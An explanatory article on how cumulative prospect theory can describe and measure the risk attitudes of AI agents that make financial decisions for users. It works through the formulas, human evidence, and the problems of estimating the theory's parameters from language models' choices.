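# Cumulative prospect theory as a description of AI agents' risk attitudes in delegated decisions

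## What a risk attitude is, and why it matters when an AI agent decides for someone

Cumulative prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between gambles. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 to account for choices that expected utility, the standard economic theory, fails to predict. In the model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and treat some stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. A few numbers, called parameters, set the strength of each tendency. Researchers have estimated these parameters for people ever since, and now also estimate them for language models, some of which have begun to make risky decisions on people's behalf.

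An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for instance by placing an order or booking a flight. A delegated decision is a choice that an agent makes for a person or organisation, called the principal, who bears the outcome. For example, the stockbroker Robinhood announced on May 27, 2026 that customers could connect an AI agent of their choice to a dedicated account, where it can trade shares with the money they deposit (*Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*, 2026). By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 such accounts (*Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*, 2026).

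The September announcement also introduced agents inside the app, so customers only have to pick a model from a company such as OpenAI and type instructions in plain English. Robinhood described these agents as "coming soon", but Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. The app asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. For agents that customers connect themselves, Robinhood's terms put all the risk of the agent's orders on the customer, and the company does not supervise or audit the agents. According to Roberts, it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

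Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about tasks they might hand to an agent, including tasks in personal finance and health. Respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or final authority. Approval is only a partial safeguard, because a customer can stop a trade that looks too risky but never sees the trades that an overcautious agent passed over.

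An agent's handling of risk matters more when its instructions leave it more to decide. "Buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves it almost nothing, but a standing order to look for opportunities overnight, which Robinhood also plans to offer, leaves it to choose how much to stake and at what odds. The agent could always take the option with the highest average return, but Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, argue that this will produce bets users find unacceptable, because people do not experience gains and losses in proportion to the money. An agent that is too cautious can also cost its user years of returns.

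### Choice under risk, on one gamble

A prospect is a gamble described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered a range of language models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The tokens are points in a game and can't be spent outside it.

The expected value (EV) of a prospect is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For this gamble, it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. Expected utility theory instead averages the utility of the payoffs, meaning how much each is worth to the chooser. Suppose the utility of *x* tokens is √*x*, so that each further token adds less utility than the one before. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0, or about 2.24. Five tokens for certain have the same utility, since √5 is also about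 2.24. Five tokens is therefore this chooser's certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble.

The risk premium here is EV minus CE, expressed as a percentage of EV, so a positive premium means risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues subtract EV from CE instead, so their risk-averse models have negative premiums. A risk-averse chooser has a CE below the EV, a risk-neutral chooser has a CE equal to the EV, and a risk-seeking chooser would turn down a sure amount above the EV for the chance of more.

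| Utility of *x* tokens | Expected utility of the gamble | CE in tokens | Risk premium | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 2.24 | 5 | 50% | averse |
| *x* | 10 | 10 | 0% | neutral |
| *x*² | 200 | 14.1 | −41% | seeking |

To find a model's CE, Mikaelson and colleagues compared the gamble with sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, presented each pair 50 times, and found where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model values the gamble and a sure 10 tokens equally. If it settles that tie by taking the sure amount, its switching point falls between 9 and 10, so a measured CE of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

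The same chooser can have very different risk premiums on different gambles. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, *u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*) for *x* dollars. For a 50/50 gamble on $100, this function gives a CE of about $38 against an EV of $50, a premium of 24%. For a 50/50 gamble on $1,000, the same function gives a CE of only about $69 against an EV of $500, a premium of 86%. Anyone who claims that an agent's attitude "shifts with the stakes" therefore has to specify whether the premium changed or the utility function did.

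Expected utility theory represents a person's risk attitude entirely by the curvature of their utility function. A person may refuse a gamble because they dislike the uncertainty or because they have little use for the larger prize. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish these two reasons, but the curvature combines them. Cumulative prospect theory is more flexible because it transforms probabilities as well as payoffs.

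The token gamble also has stated odds, unlike a stock market. An agent that sells everything may be averse to risk, or it may have judged the market more dangerous than its principal would. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separate these explanations by asking a model first how risky a situation looks and then what it will do. They use "risk attitude" only for the step from judgement to action. An agent that misreads the odds needs better information rather than a different risk attitude.

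### Three meanings of "the agent's risk attitude"

A model's default risk attitude is the pattern in the choices it makes when nobody has told it how much risk to take. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this attitude in twelve models. In each prompt, they described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) and asked the model which it preferred. All twelve were risk-averse, and their estimated aversion varied by a factor of nearly four.

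A difference of that size is enough to change what a customer ends up owning. If one fund has an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 5% with 10%, then at the estimated values Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would favour the first and Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) the second. These defaults come from one-letter answers with no written reasoning, and from models older than those a Robinhood customer can now pick, so the figures may not hold for today's agents. The principal still has a problem, because no instruction can cover every decision in advance, and the agent's default risk attitude will shape the decisions left uncovered.

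A model can also try to estimate what its principal would want, and this estimate may be far from its default risk attitude. On a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues found that the model Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 when it played for itself and 7.8 when they asked it to estimate a human user's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 in both cases.

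*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested the accuracy of such estimates on 267 US adults. Each participant chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote a prompt describing their own preferences, and then chose between 13 new pairs. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, and 71% from the prompt. Coin-flipping would score 50%, and two of the new pairs were easy by design, so the agent's estimates of people's preferences were still rough. Much of the prompts' shortfall came from participants' difficulty putting their preferences into words.

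The remaining possibility is to give the agent an attitude, by instruction or by training. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports experiments in which the instructions described the attitude with a price. The one for risk neutrality was "You would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." Such instructions changed behaviour considerably, sometimes where risk attitude should make no difference. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is the item's full value to the bidder, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Models told to be risk-averse nonetheless bid further below that value, with the average shortfall growing from 2.67 to 4.71. They had evidently taken "risk-averse" as a general instruction to hold back.

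Training can hit a numerical target more exactly. Buchanan and Foster adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 on their scale. They then measured 0.00456 on portfolio menus that the model had not seen in training, though these had the same form as the training menus.

Researchers can fit cumulative prospect theory to choices made under any of these conditions, but a fitted parameter means little unless the reader knows which condition produced it. A loss-aversion estimate from a model choosing for itself describes the model's default attitude. A customer who uses the model to trade may care much more about how the model estimates the customer's own wishes. Fitting the theory can't settle which attitude an agent ought to act on, because that is an ethical question.

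### Three tests of the theory

Whether the theory describes an AI agent's risk attitude breaks down into three questions, each harder to pass than it may look.

There is some evidence that the theory can predict an agent's choices in tasks like those that supplied the data. Marks and Vollberg had nine models choose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles, and versions of prospect theory fitted the choices best for eight of them, with an accuracy between 73% and 95%. Every gamble had even odds, so we can't infer from this result how the same models treat a 1% chance of ruin.

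**Identification** is the question of whether the data fix the parameter values or whether other values would fit equally well. Suppose an agent's CE for the token gamble is 5 tokens. Its utility may follow √*x* while it takes the 50% at face value, as in the table. Or it may value every token equally but treat the 50% chance as if it were 25%, because 0.25 × 20 is also 5. Repeating this gamble cannot separate the two explanations, but a new prospect can. For a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise 10, the curved utility gives a CE of about 14.6 and the distorted probability gives 12.5. A researcher who picked the wrong explanation would fit the old gamble perfectly and still mispredict the new one.

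**Transfer** is the extent to which the same parameter values predict an agent's choices in other prompts and settings. The agent's stability and consistency both affect it. An agent is stable if its choices stay the same when only irrelevant features of the prompt change, such as the order of the options. It is consistent if its risk attitude stays the same when something of substance changes, such as the stakes, the domain or the person affected. Inconsistency can be desirable, since a principal may well want more caution with a pension than with pocket money. But the more the agent's risk attitude varies, the less a test in one setting helps predict its choices in another.

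Deployers need to test whether a risk attitude measured on lotteries carries over to the decisions they will delegate to the agent. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a fund manager who tries out a model on a small sum and then hands it the whole portfolio. In their data, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral on the token gamble, almost regardless of wording, and on a gamble with an expected value of $10. At an expected value of $10 million, its risk premium was about 8%, meaning it would give up about $800,000 of expected payoff to avoid the gamble. A parameter fitted only to the small gambles would have predicted a premium near zero.

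A good fit cannot rule this out, because the fit may reflect the form of the task more than any lasting disposition. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk-neutral largely because they calculate the expected value whenever a question makes that easy. If so, neutral parameters describe the calculation, and we can't use them to predict what the model will do when a decision comes without clear numbers.

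Dhoot and colleagues tested models that had learned risk aversion from menus of options with stated probabilities. When the models could instead divide a budget freely, they often answered in the template they had learned and committed the whole budget to the gamble. Other training methods worked better on some models, so the failure is not inevitable, but the models' answers to the original menus would not have revealed it.

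Some patterns do hold across settings. Sun and colleagues compared six models on flying a drone, sorting hospital patients by urgency and investing money, and five kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A stable ranking would help a deployer choose the more careful of two models, but it would not show how much expected return either one would give up.

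## How cumulative prospect theory values a gamble

### The Allais paradox and the 1979 theory

Expected utility theory has room for cautious and bold choosers, but some common choices fit no utility function at all. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. It consists of two decisions:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
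| Second decision | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A in the first decision and B in the second. If we set the utility of nothing to 0 and write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, choosing A in the first decision means that *u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). Choosing B in the second means that 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1). These two inequalities contradict each other, whatever the shape of the utility function.

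Professional money managers also show the paradox. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 of them two decisions with the same structure, in which prizes of $25,000 or $75,000 depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones share index. In the first decision, 68% took a sure $25,000, and in the second, 77% took the riskier bet. More than half (53%) made both choices.

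In Allais's first decision, moving from A to B lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99%. In the second, the same move lowers it from 11% to 10%. The paradox arises because people care much more about losing that one percentage point when it means losing certainty.

Kahneman and Tversky built this reaction into their 1979 prospect theory, which changed expected utility theory in two ways. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point instead of valuing their total wealth. Second, they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of by the probability. These weights are higher than the probabilities when the probabilities are small, and lower when they are moderate or high.

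### From separate to cumulative weights

The 1979 theory turned each probability into a weight separately, which can make a chooser prefer a plainly worse gamble. Suppose that someone gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.132 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.186. For simplicity, suppose also that they value money in proportion to its amount. They compare two gambles:

- Gamble A offers a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing.
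- Gamble B offers a 5% chance of $100, a 5% chance of $99 and otherwise nothing.

The chance of winning is the same, but half of B's wins pay a dollar less. So A dominates B, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. If each outcome's probability is weighted separately, A is worth 0.186 × $100 = $18.60, while B is worth 0.132 × $100 + 0.132 × $99, or about $26. B gets the higher value because splitting one 10% chance into two 5% chances raises the total weight from 0.186 to 0.264.

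The 1979 theory can avoid predicting that people choose dominated options by assuming that they notice and discard those options before valuing anything. Some economists disliked this assumption, and the theory also did not extend readily to gambles with many outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version solves both problems by weighting cumulative probabilities, an idea the economist John Quiggin had proposed in 1982.

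The chooser first ranks the outcomes. In gamble B, the chance of winning at least $99 is 10%, which has a weight of 0.186. Of that weight, 0.132 goes to the $100 prize and the remaining 0.054 to the $99 prize. B is now worth 0.132 × $100 + 0.054 × $99, about five cents less than A, so the chooser picks A.

In cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability, a property called rank dependence. A 5% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.132, while the same chance of the next best outcome gets 0.054. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that this version, unlike the original, cannot explain why people sometimes choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to spot.

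### The formulas

The value function converts an outcome *x*, measured from the reference point, into subjective value:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for gains (*x* ≥ 0)

*v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β for losses (*x* < 0)

With exponents below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The loss aversion parameter (λ) multiplies the value of losses, so at λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain.

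A weighting function for gains and another for losses convert probabilities into weights:

*w*⁺(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

*w*⁻(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

If γ and δ equal 1, each weight equals the probability. If they are below 1, the weighting curve is steep near 0% and 100% and flatter in between, so a chooser reacts little to the difference between 40% and 50%.

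The decision weight of a gain is *w*⁺ applied to the probability of winning at least that much, minus *w*⁺ applied to the probability of winning more. Losses are weighted in the same way, using *w*⁻ and the probabilities of losing at least that much and of losing more. Probability is therefore accumulated from the most extreme gain or loss towards the reference point. The value of the gamble, *V*, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its decision weight.

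Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, each student compared 56 gambles, with outcomes of up to $400, against lists of sure amounts, and worked through eight further problems, six of which mixed gains with losses. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. They produce these weights:

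| Stated probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The figures for 1% and 99% are the least trustworthy. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula worked well between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether.

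This example uses all the parts together. A gamble has a 10% chance of winning $200, a 40% chance of winning $50 and a 50% chance of losing $50, so its EV is $15.

| Outcome | Value | Decision weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$200 | 105.9 | *w*⁺(0.10) = 0.186 | 19.7 |
| +$50 | 31.3 | *w*⁺(0.50) − *w*⁺(0.10) = 0.234 | 7.3 |
| −$50 | −70.4 | *w*⁻(0.50) = 0.454 | −31.9 |

The products add up to −4.9, the same value as a sure loss of about $2.40. A person with the median parameters would therefore pay up to about $2.40 to get out of a gamble that earns $15 on average. Loss aversion accounts for much of this, because it makes the possible loss of $50 count for more than twice the possible gain of $50. Rank dependence also contributes, because a 40% chance on its own would have a weight of 0.370 instead of 0.234.

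With the same weights, the theory allows the Allais paradox, but the median parameters don't predict it. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. These weights produce Allais's pair of choices if the chooser values $5 million at between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. With an exponent of 0.88, however, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much, so the median parameters predict that the chooser will take the option with a chance at $5 million in both decisions. The weighting function has the right shape, but the value function was fitted to prizes of a few hundred dollars and is too close to linear for prizes in the millions. Even for people, then, parameters estimated at one scale can mispredict choices at another.

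### The fourfold pattern

For a chance *p* of a prize *x* and otherwise nothing, the CE is the sure amount *c* that satisfies *c*^α = *w*⁺(*p*) × *x*^α, so *c* = *x* × *w*⁺(*p*)^(1/α). For a 5% chance of $100, this gives $100 × 0.132^(1/0.88), or about $10. The same formula works for losses, with *w*⁻ and β in place of *w*⁺ and α, because λ appears on both sides and cancels. A researcher who uses only gains, or only losses, can therefore learn nothing about loss aversion.

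| Prospect | EV | CE from the median parameters | Median CE in the experiment | Risk premium | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | −100% | seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | 19% | averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | 65% | averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | −13% | seeking |

The premiums are based on the unrounded certainty equivalents that the parameters imply. For losses, they are percentages of the expected value's absolute value, so a positive premium still means risk aversion. This fourfold pattern would explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, and why someone facing an almost certain loss may gamble to avoid it.

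These risk attitudes come mostly from probability weighting. If γ were 1, the curvature of the value function would put the CE of the 5% chance of winning at about $3, below the EV, and the chooser would be risk-averse. Overweighting the 5% raises the CE to $10 and makes the chooser risk-seeking. For the 95% chance of winning, curvature alone would give a CE of about $94, barely below the EV, so nearly all of the risk aversion comes from treating 95% as if it were 79%.

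In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern, but they did not show a general taste or distaste for risk. A student's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to the same student's caution about unlikely losses, with an average correlation of about 0.05. "Risk-averse" is therefore an incomplete description of anyone the theory fits. A deployer who tested an AI agent only on likely gains would see one row of the table and could easily be wrong about the other three.

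The students received a flat $25 and played none of the gambles. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this probably mattered little, citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, those students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average.

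Loss aversion affects the value of gambles that mix gains and losses. For a 50:50 gamble that risks $100, the smallest acceptable prize *x* satisfies 0.421 × *x*^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.454 × 100^0.88, which gives about $274. With loss aversion alone, it would be about $251. The other $23 or so arises because a 50% chance of losing has slightly more weight than a 50% chance of winning.

The median student asked for only $202. With the other parameters at their median values, that answer implies a λ of about 1.7. The published medians together, including the λ of 2.25, therefore predict more caution than students showed on the experiment's most direct test of it.

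Another pair of problems shows why the theory needs a reference point. Students compared two 50:50 gambles. The first would lose $20 or win $50, and the second would lose $50 or win a prize. They named the prize that would make the two gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112, which is $62 more than the first gamble's prize, to make up for a loss that was $30 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or a prize. Now that neither gamble could lose money, the students wanted a prize only $29 larger to make up for the same $30 difference in the worse outcome.

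### How well the theory describes people

The 1979 findings have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local currencies. They found the original result on 94% of the questions. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between questions also matched the 1979 results, including those modelled on the Allais paradox. Most effects were smaller than in the original, and the weakest was the tendency for risk attitudes to reverse between gains and losses.

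Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices that people made. That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because 44% of pairs also fitted expected utility theory, and any pair that does so fits some version of prospect theory. This leaves 47% of pairs that fitted only prospect theory. These questions test the direction of people's choices, so the replication does not give parameter values or show that the cumulative version is better than the original.

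Loss aversion has a much larger body of estimates. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The estimates are skewed, with a median of 1.69 reported in a working-paper version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021).

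A stricter analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues went back to the raw data of 17 articles, fitted one model to all of them and estimated a mean λ of 1.31. An AI agent with a λ of 1.3 therefore looks unusually bold compared with the 1992 students but ordinary compared with that reanalysis. Comparing λ across studies is even harder when α and β differ, because λ then depends on the unit of money. The same choices produce one value in dollars and another in cents.

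The other parameters vary widely too. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. The mean exponents were about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which imply a much more curved value function than the 1992 estimate of 0.88. Insensitivity to probability was the most dependable finding. The paper put the chance that a new study would find it at about 99%, although some economists now doubt that it reflects a preference.

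The strength of the insensitivity was much harder to predict. Study characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the measurement method was the best predictor of the estimates. For instance, experiments that used lists of sure amounts found less curved value functions than experiments that offered one pair of options at a time. A preference should not depend on how someone asks about it, but the estimates varied with the method, so researchers who compare a language model with people should at least ask both the same questions in the same format.

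### What the user of the theory has to supply

The formulas can be applied only after someone has decided what counts as a gain. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people frame a problem before they value it, but offer no formal theory of how they frame it. Suppose an agent manages a share that its principal bought for $100. The share now trades at $80, and its price will end at either $60 or $100 with equal probability. Selling and holding both have an expected value of $80.

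If the reference point is the purchase price, selling is a sure loss of $20, while holding carries a 50% chance of losing $40. At the median parameters, that chance is as bad as a sure loss of about $16, so the agent should hold. If the reference point is today's price, selling brings no gain or loss, while holding gives an equal chance of gaining or losing $20. That gamble is as bad as a sure loss of about $4, so the agent should sell. A researcher who chooses the reference point after seeing the agent's decision can make the theory fit either decision.

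Someone also had to estimate the 50% in this example, since markets don't come with stated odds. The general form of the theory covers this case by attaching weights directly to events, such as a rise in the Dow Jones. These weights reflect both how likely the chooser thinks the event is and how the chooser feels about the uncertainty. People also treat sources of uncertainty differently, and often prefer betting on subjects they know well to betting on chance devices with matched odds. Weights measured with stated probabilities may therefore not apply when an agent has to estimate the probabilities itself.

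Finally, the theory ranks options, but real choosers are not perfectly reliable, and language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. The user has to add a rule that turns values into choices. A common one makes the probability of choosing option A over option B equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−θ(*V*(A) − *V*(B)))),

where θ is choice sensitivity. For example, the median parameters value a 50% chance of $100 at 24.2 and a sure $35 at 22.8. With θ = 0.5, the chooser takes the gamble about two times in three, and with θ = 5, almost every time. Both choosers have the same CE, about $37, and differ only in how reliably they act on it. This rule is one of many. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, built 256 versions of the theory from 20 published functions for value, weighting and choice, and found that how well one part performed depended on the others.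 A parameter value has a clear meaning only alongside the formulas that produced it.

The type of gamble also limits what researchers can learn. When a gamble offers a prize or nothing, the prize has the weight *w*⁺(*p*) whether the chooser weights probabilities separately or cumulatively. According to Imai and colleagues, over 80% of the tasks in the human studies they collected had just two outcomes. Most studies of language models also use two-outcome gambles, such as the 50% chance of 20 tokens in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues. A good fit to such data can support the value function and the distortion of probabilities, but it does not test the rank dependence that makes the theory cumulative.

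Investments usually have more than two outcomes, and the two kinds of weighting can then give very different values. For example, a gamble might have 20 equally likely prizes, one at each whole dollar from $81 to $100. Cumulative weights add up to 1, so the CE must fall between $81 and $100. Separate weights of 0.132 each add up to 2.6, and at the median exponent they give a CE of about $270, even though the largest prize is $100. Both methods put the same value on a 5% chance of $100, so a researcher has to offer a language model gambles with at least three outcomes to find out which method describes it.

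## How the parameters are estimated from a model's choices, and when the data cannot fix them

Researchers cannot observe loss aversion or probability weighting directly, so they offer a language model many gambles, record how often it takes each option, and search for the parameter values that best reproduce those frequencies. The search nearly always returns an answer, even when very different values would fit the data equally well.

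### Collecting the choices

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used this procedure on seven language models. They took their gambles from an experiment that Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen published in 2010, based on work in Vietnam. It has 35 pairs of gambles in three series:

- In series 1 (14 pairs), the safer option pays $40 with a probability of 30% and otherwise $10. The riskier option pays a prize with a probability of 10% and otherwise $5. The prize rises from $68 to $1,700.
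- In series 2 (14 pairs), the safer option pays $40 with a probability of 90% and otherwise $30. The riskier option pays a prize with a probability of 70% and otherwise $5. The prize rises from $54 to $130.
- In series 3 (7 pairs), every option has a 50% chance of a gain and a 50% chance of a loss. The first pair compares winning $25 or losing $4 with winning $30 or losing $21.

In series 1 and 2, a consistent chooser switches to the riskier option once the prize is large enough. The switching point depends on the parameters:

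| Chooser | Switches in series 1 at | Switches in series 2 at |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value (α = 1, γ = 1) | $150 | $54 |
| Has a curved value function (α = 0.7, γ = 1) | $300 | $60 |
| Distorts probabilities (α = 1, γ = 0.61) | $93 | $68 |

A curved value function makes the chooser hold out for a larger prize before switching in both series. Probability weighting makes the chooser switch at a smaller prize in series 1, where the chance of winning is 10%, and at a larger prize in series 2, where it is 70%, so comparing the two series can separate curvature from weighting. Series 3 is used to estimate λ.

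Wang and colleagues gave each pair to each model 256 times, for a total of 8,960 choices per model, whereas a person usually answers each question once. They told five models to answer without reasoning. They let the other two reason but forbade them to calculate expected values, so the estimates describe models working under those restrictions.

The main alternative to lists of paired gambles is to measure certainty equivalents (CEs), as Mikaelson and colleagues did with the token gamble. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes a method that takes far fewer prompts, in which researchers ask the model to state its CE for each gamble and then fit the parameters to the stated amounts. But they cannot estimate choice sensitivity (θ) from stated amounts, which involve no choices, and the model may state an amount other than the one at which it would switch.

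### Fitting the theory

To fit the theory to choices, a computer starts with a guess for each parameter. It values both options in each pair, turns the difference into a predicted choice probability with the logistic rule, compares this with the observed frequency and adjusts the guess. Most researchers use maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. If a model took the safer option *k* times out of *n* and the parameters predict a probability *p*, the computer maximises

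*k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*),

added up over all the pairs. For a model that took the safer option in 192 of 256 samples, this expression is highest at *p* = 0.75.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, estimated the parameters for 20 language models and a group of 360 people by minimising the squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies. They ran each search from 20 different starting guesses, because a search can get stuck on values that fit better than nearby ones but are not the best overall. They also kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000.

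The logistic rule suits language models unusually well. A model scores every possible next word or word fragment and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that, when the answer is a single letter, this conversion is exactly the kind of choice rule economists already use. The researcher controls a setting in the conversion called temperature, and halving it doubles θ. A model that picks an option 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 88% of the time at 0.5, with no change in its preferences. Ge and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Wang and colleagues used 0.7, so the same model would have looked more decisive in Wang and colleagues' study.

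Wang and colleagues also left θ out of their formula, which amounts to fixing it at 1, so their estimates of the other parameters reflect inconsistent answers as well as risk attitude. In series 2, when the prize is $72, the safer option has an expected value (EV) of $39 and the riskier one $51.90. At θ = 1, a risk-neutral chooser should take the riskier option practically every time. If a risk-neutral but unreliable chooser takes it only 59% of the time, an α of about 0.5 fits that pair, which makes the chooser look cautious. All seven models had an α between 0.43 and 0.60, and some of that apparent caution may be noise.

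### What a confidence interval means for one model

Wang and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They simulate new sets of choices from the fitted probabilities, refit the theory to each set, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

When a human study resamples its participants, the interval shows how much an estimate might change if the researchers had recruited other people. An interval from repeated samples of one language model shows only how much the estimate might change if someone ran the same prompts on that model again. Taking a hundred times as many samples would make the interval about ten times narrower without testing the model on any new gambles. When researchers can inspect a model's internal scores, as Buchanan and Foster do for open models, they can read the choice probabilities directly, which removes this sampling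 uncertainty but not the uncertainty about other wordings and other gambles.

The bootstrap also assumes that the theory is right, because it simulates the new choices from the theory's predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues estimate an α of 0.585, with an interval from 0.578 to 0.592. This estimate is precise, but the theory does not describe the model's choices. The fitted theory's predictions differed from the model's choice frequencies by 33 percentage points on average.

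The simulated choices are also independent of each other, whereas the model's prompts included some of its earlier answers. Marks and Vollberg resample whole participants instead of single choices, a common way to keep related answers together.

Repeating a question is least useful when a model always gives the same answer. Several models in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues switched cleanly between 9 and 10 tokens on the token gamble. The interval for their CE runs from 9.02 to 9.98, almost the whole gap between the two offers. More repetitions would hardly narrow it, but adding offers of 9.25, 9.5 and 9.75 tokens would narrow it.

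Wang and colleagues judge the fit by two measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and they accept up to 0.20. McFadden's pseudo-*R*² compares the theory with coin-flipping, where 0 means no improvement, and they require at least 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests.

The pseudo-*R*² depends on both how well the theory describes the choices and how consistent those choices are. If a model takes one option 60% of the time and the theory predicts exactly 60%, the pseudo-*R*² is only 0.03. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee sensible parameters. Qwen2.5-7B passed with a λ of 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed, which would mean that it gives losses almost no weight.

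### A 50:50 gamble cannot separate curvature from weighting

GPT-4.1 had an average CE of 7.57 tokens in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, for a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. According to the theory,

20 × *w*⁺(0.5)^(1/α) = 7.57.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so every value of α has a matching weight for the 50% chance. Four of the solutions are below, with the CEs they predict for other chances of the same prize.

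| Explanation | α | γ | CE at 50% | CE at 10% | CE at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved value function only | 0.71 | 1 | 7.57 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| Small chances overweighted | 1 | 0.54 | 7.57 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Small chances underweighted | 1 | 1.87 | 7.57 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Some curvature, small chances overweighted | 0.88 | 0.62 | 7.57 | 2.9 | 13.8 |

In both rows with a straight value function, the chooser treats 50% as if it were about 38%. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives 50% the same weight for any γ and its reciprocal, so these rows agree at 50% even though one overweights small chances and the other underweights them. We therefore can't tell from the token gamble whether GPT-4.1 would overpay for a lottery ticket or refuse one at a fair price. The last row is close to the median student in the 1992 study. Someone who fitted only γ and borrowed the human α of 0.88 could conclude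 that GPT-4.1 weights probabilities like a person, but the other three rows fit the data equally well.

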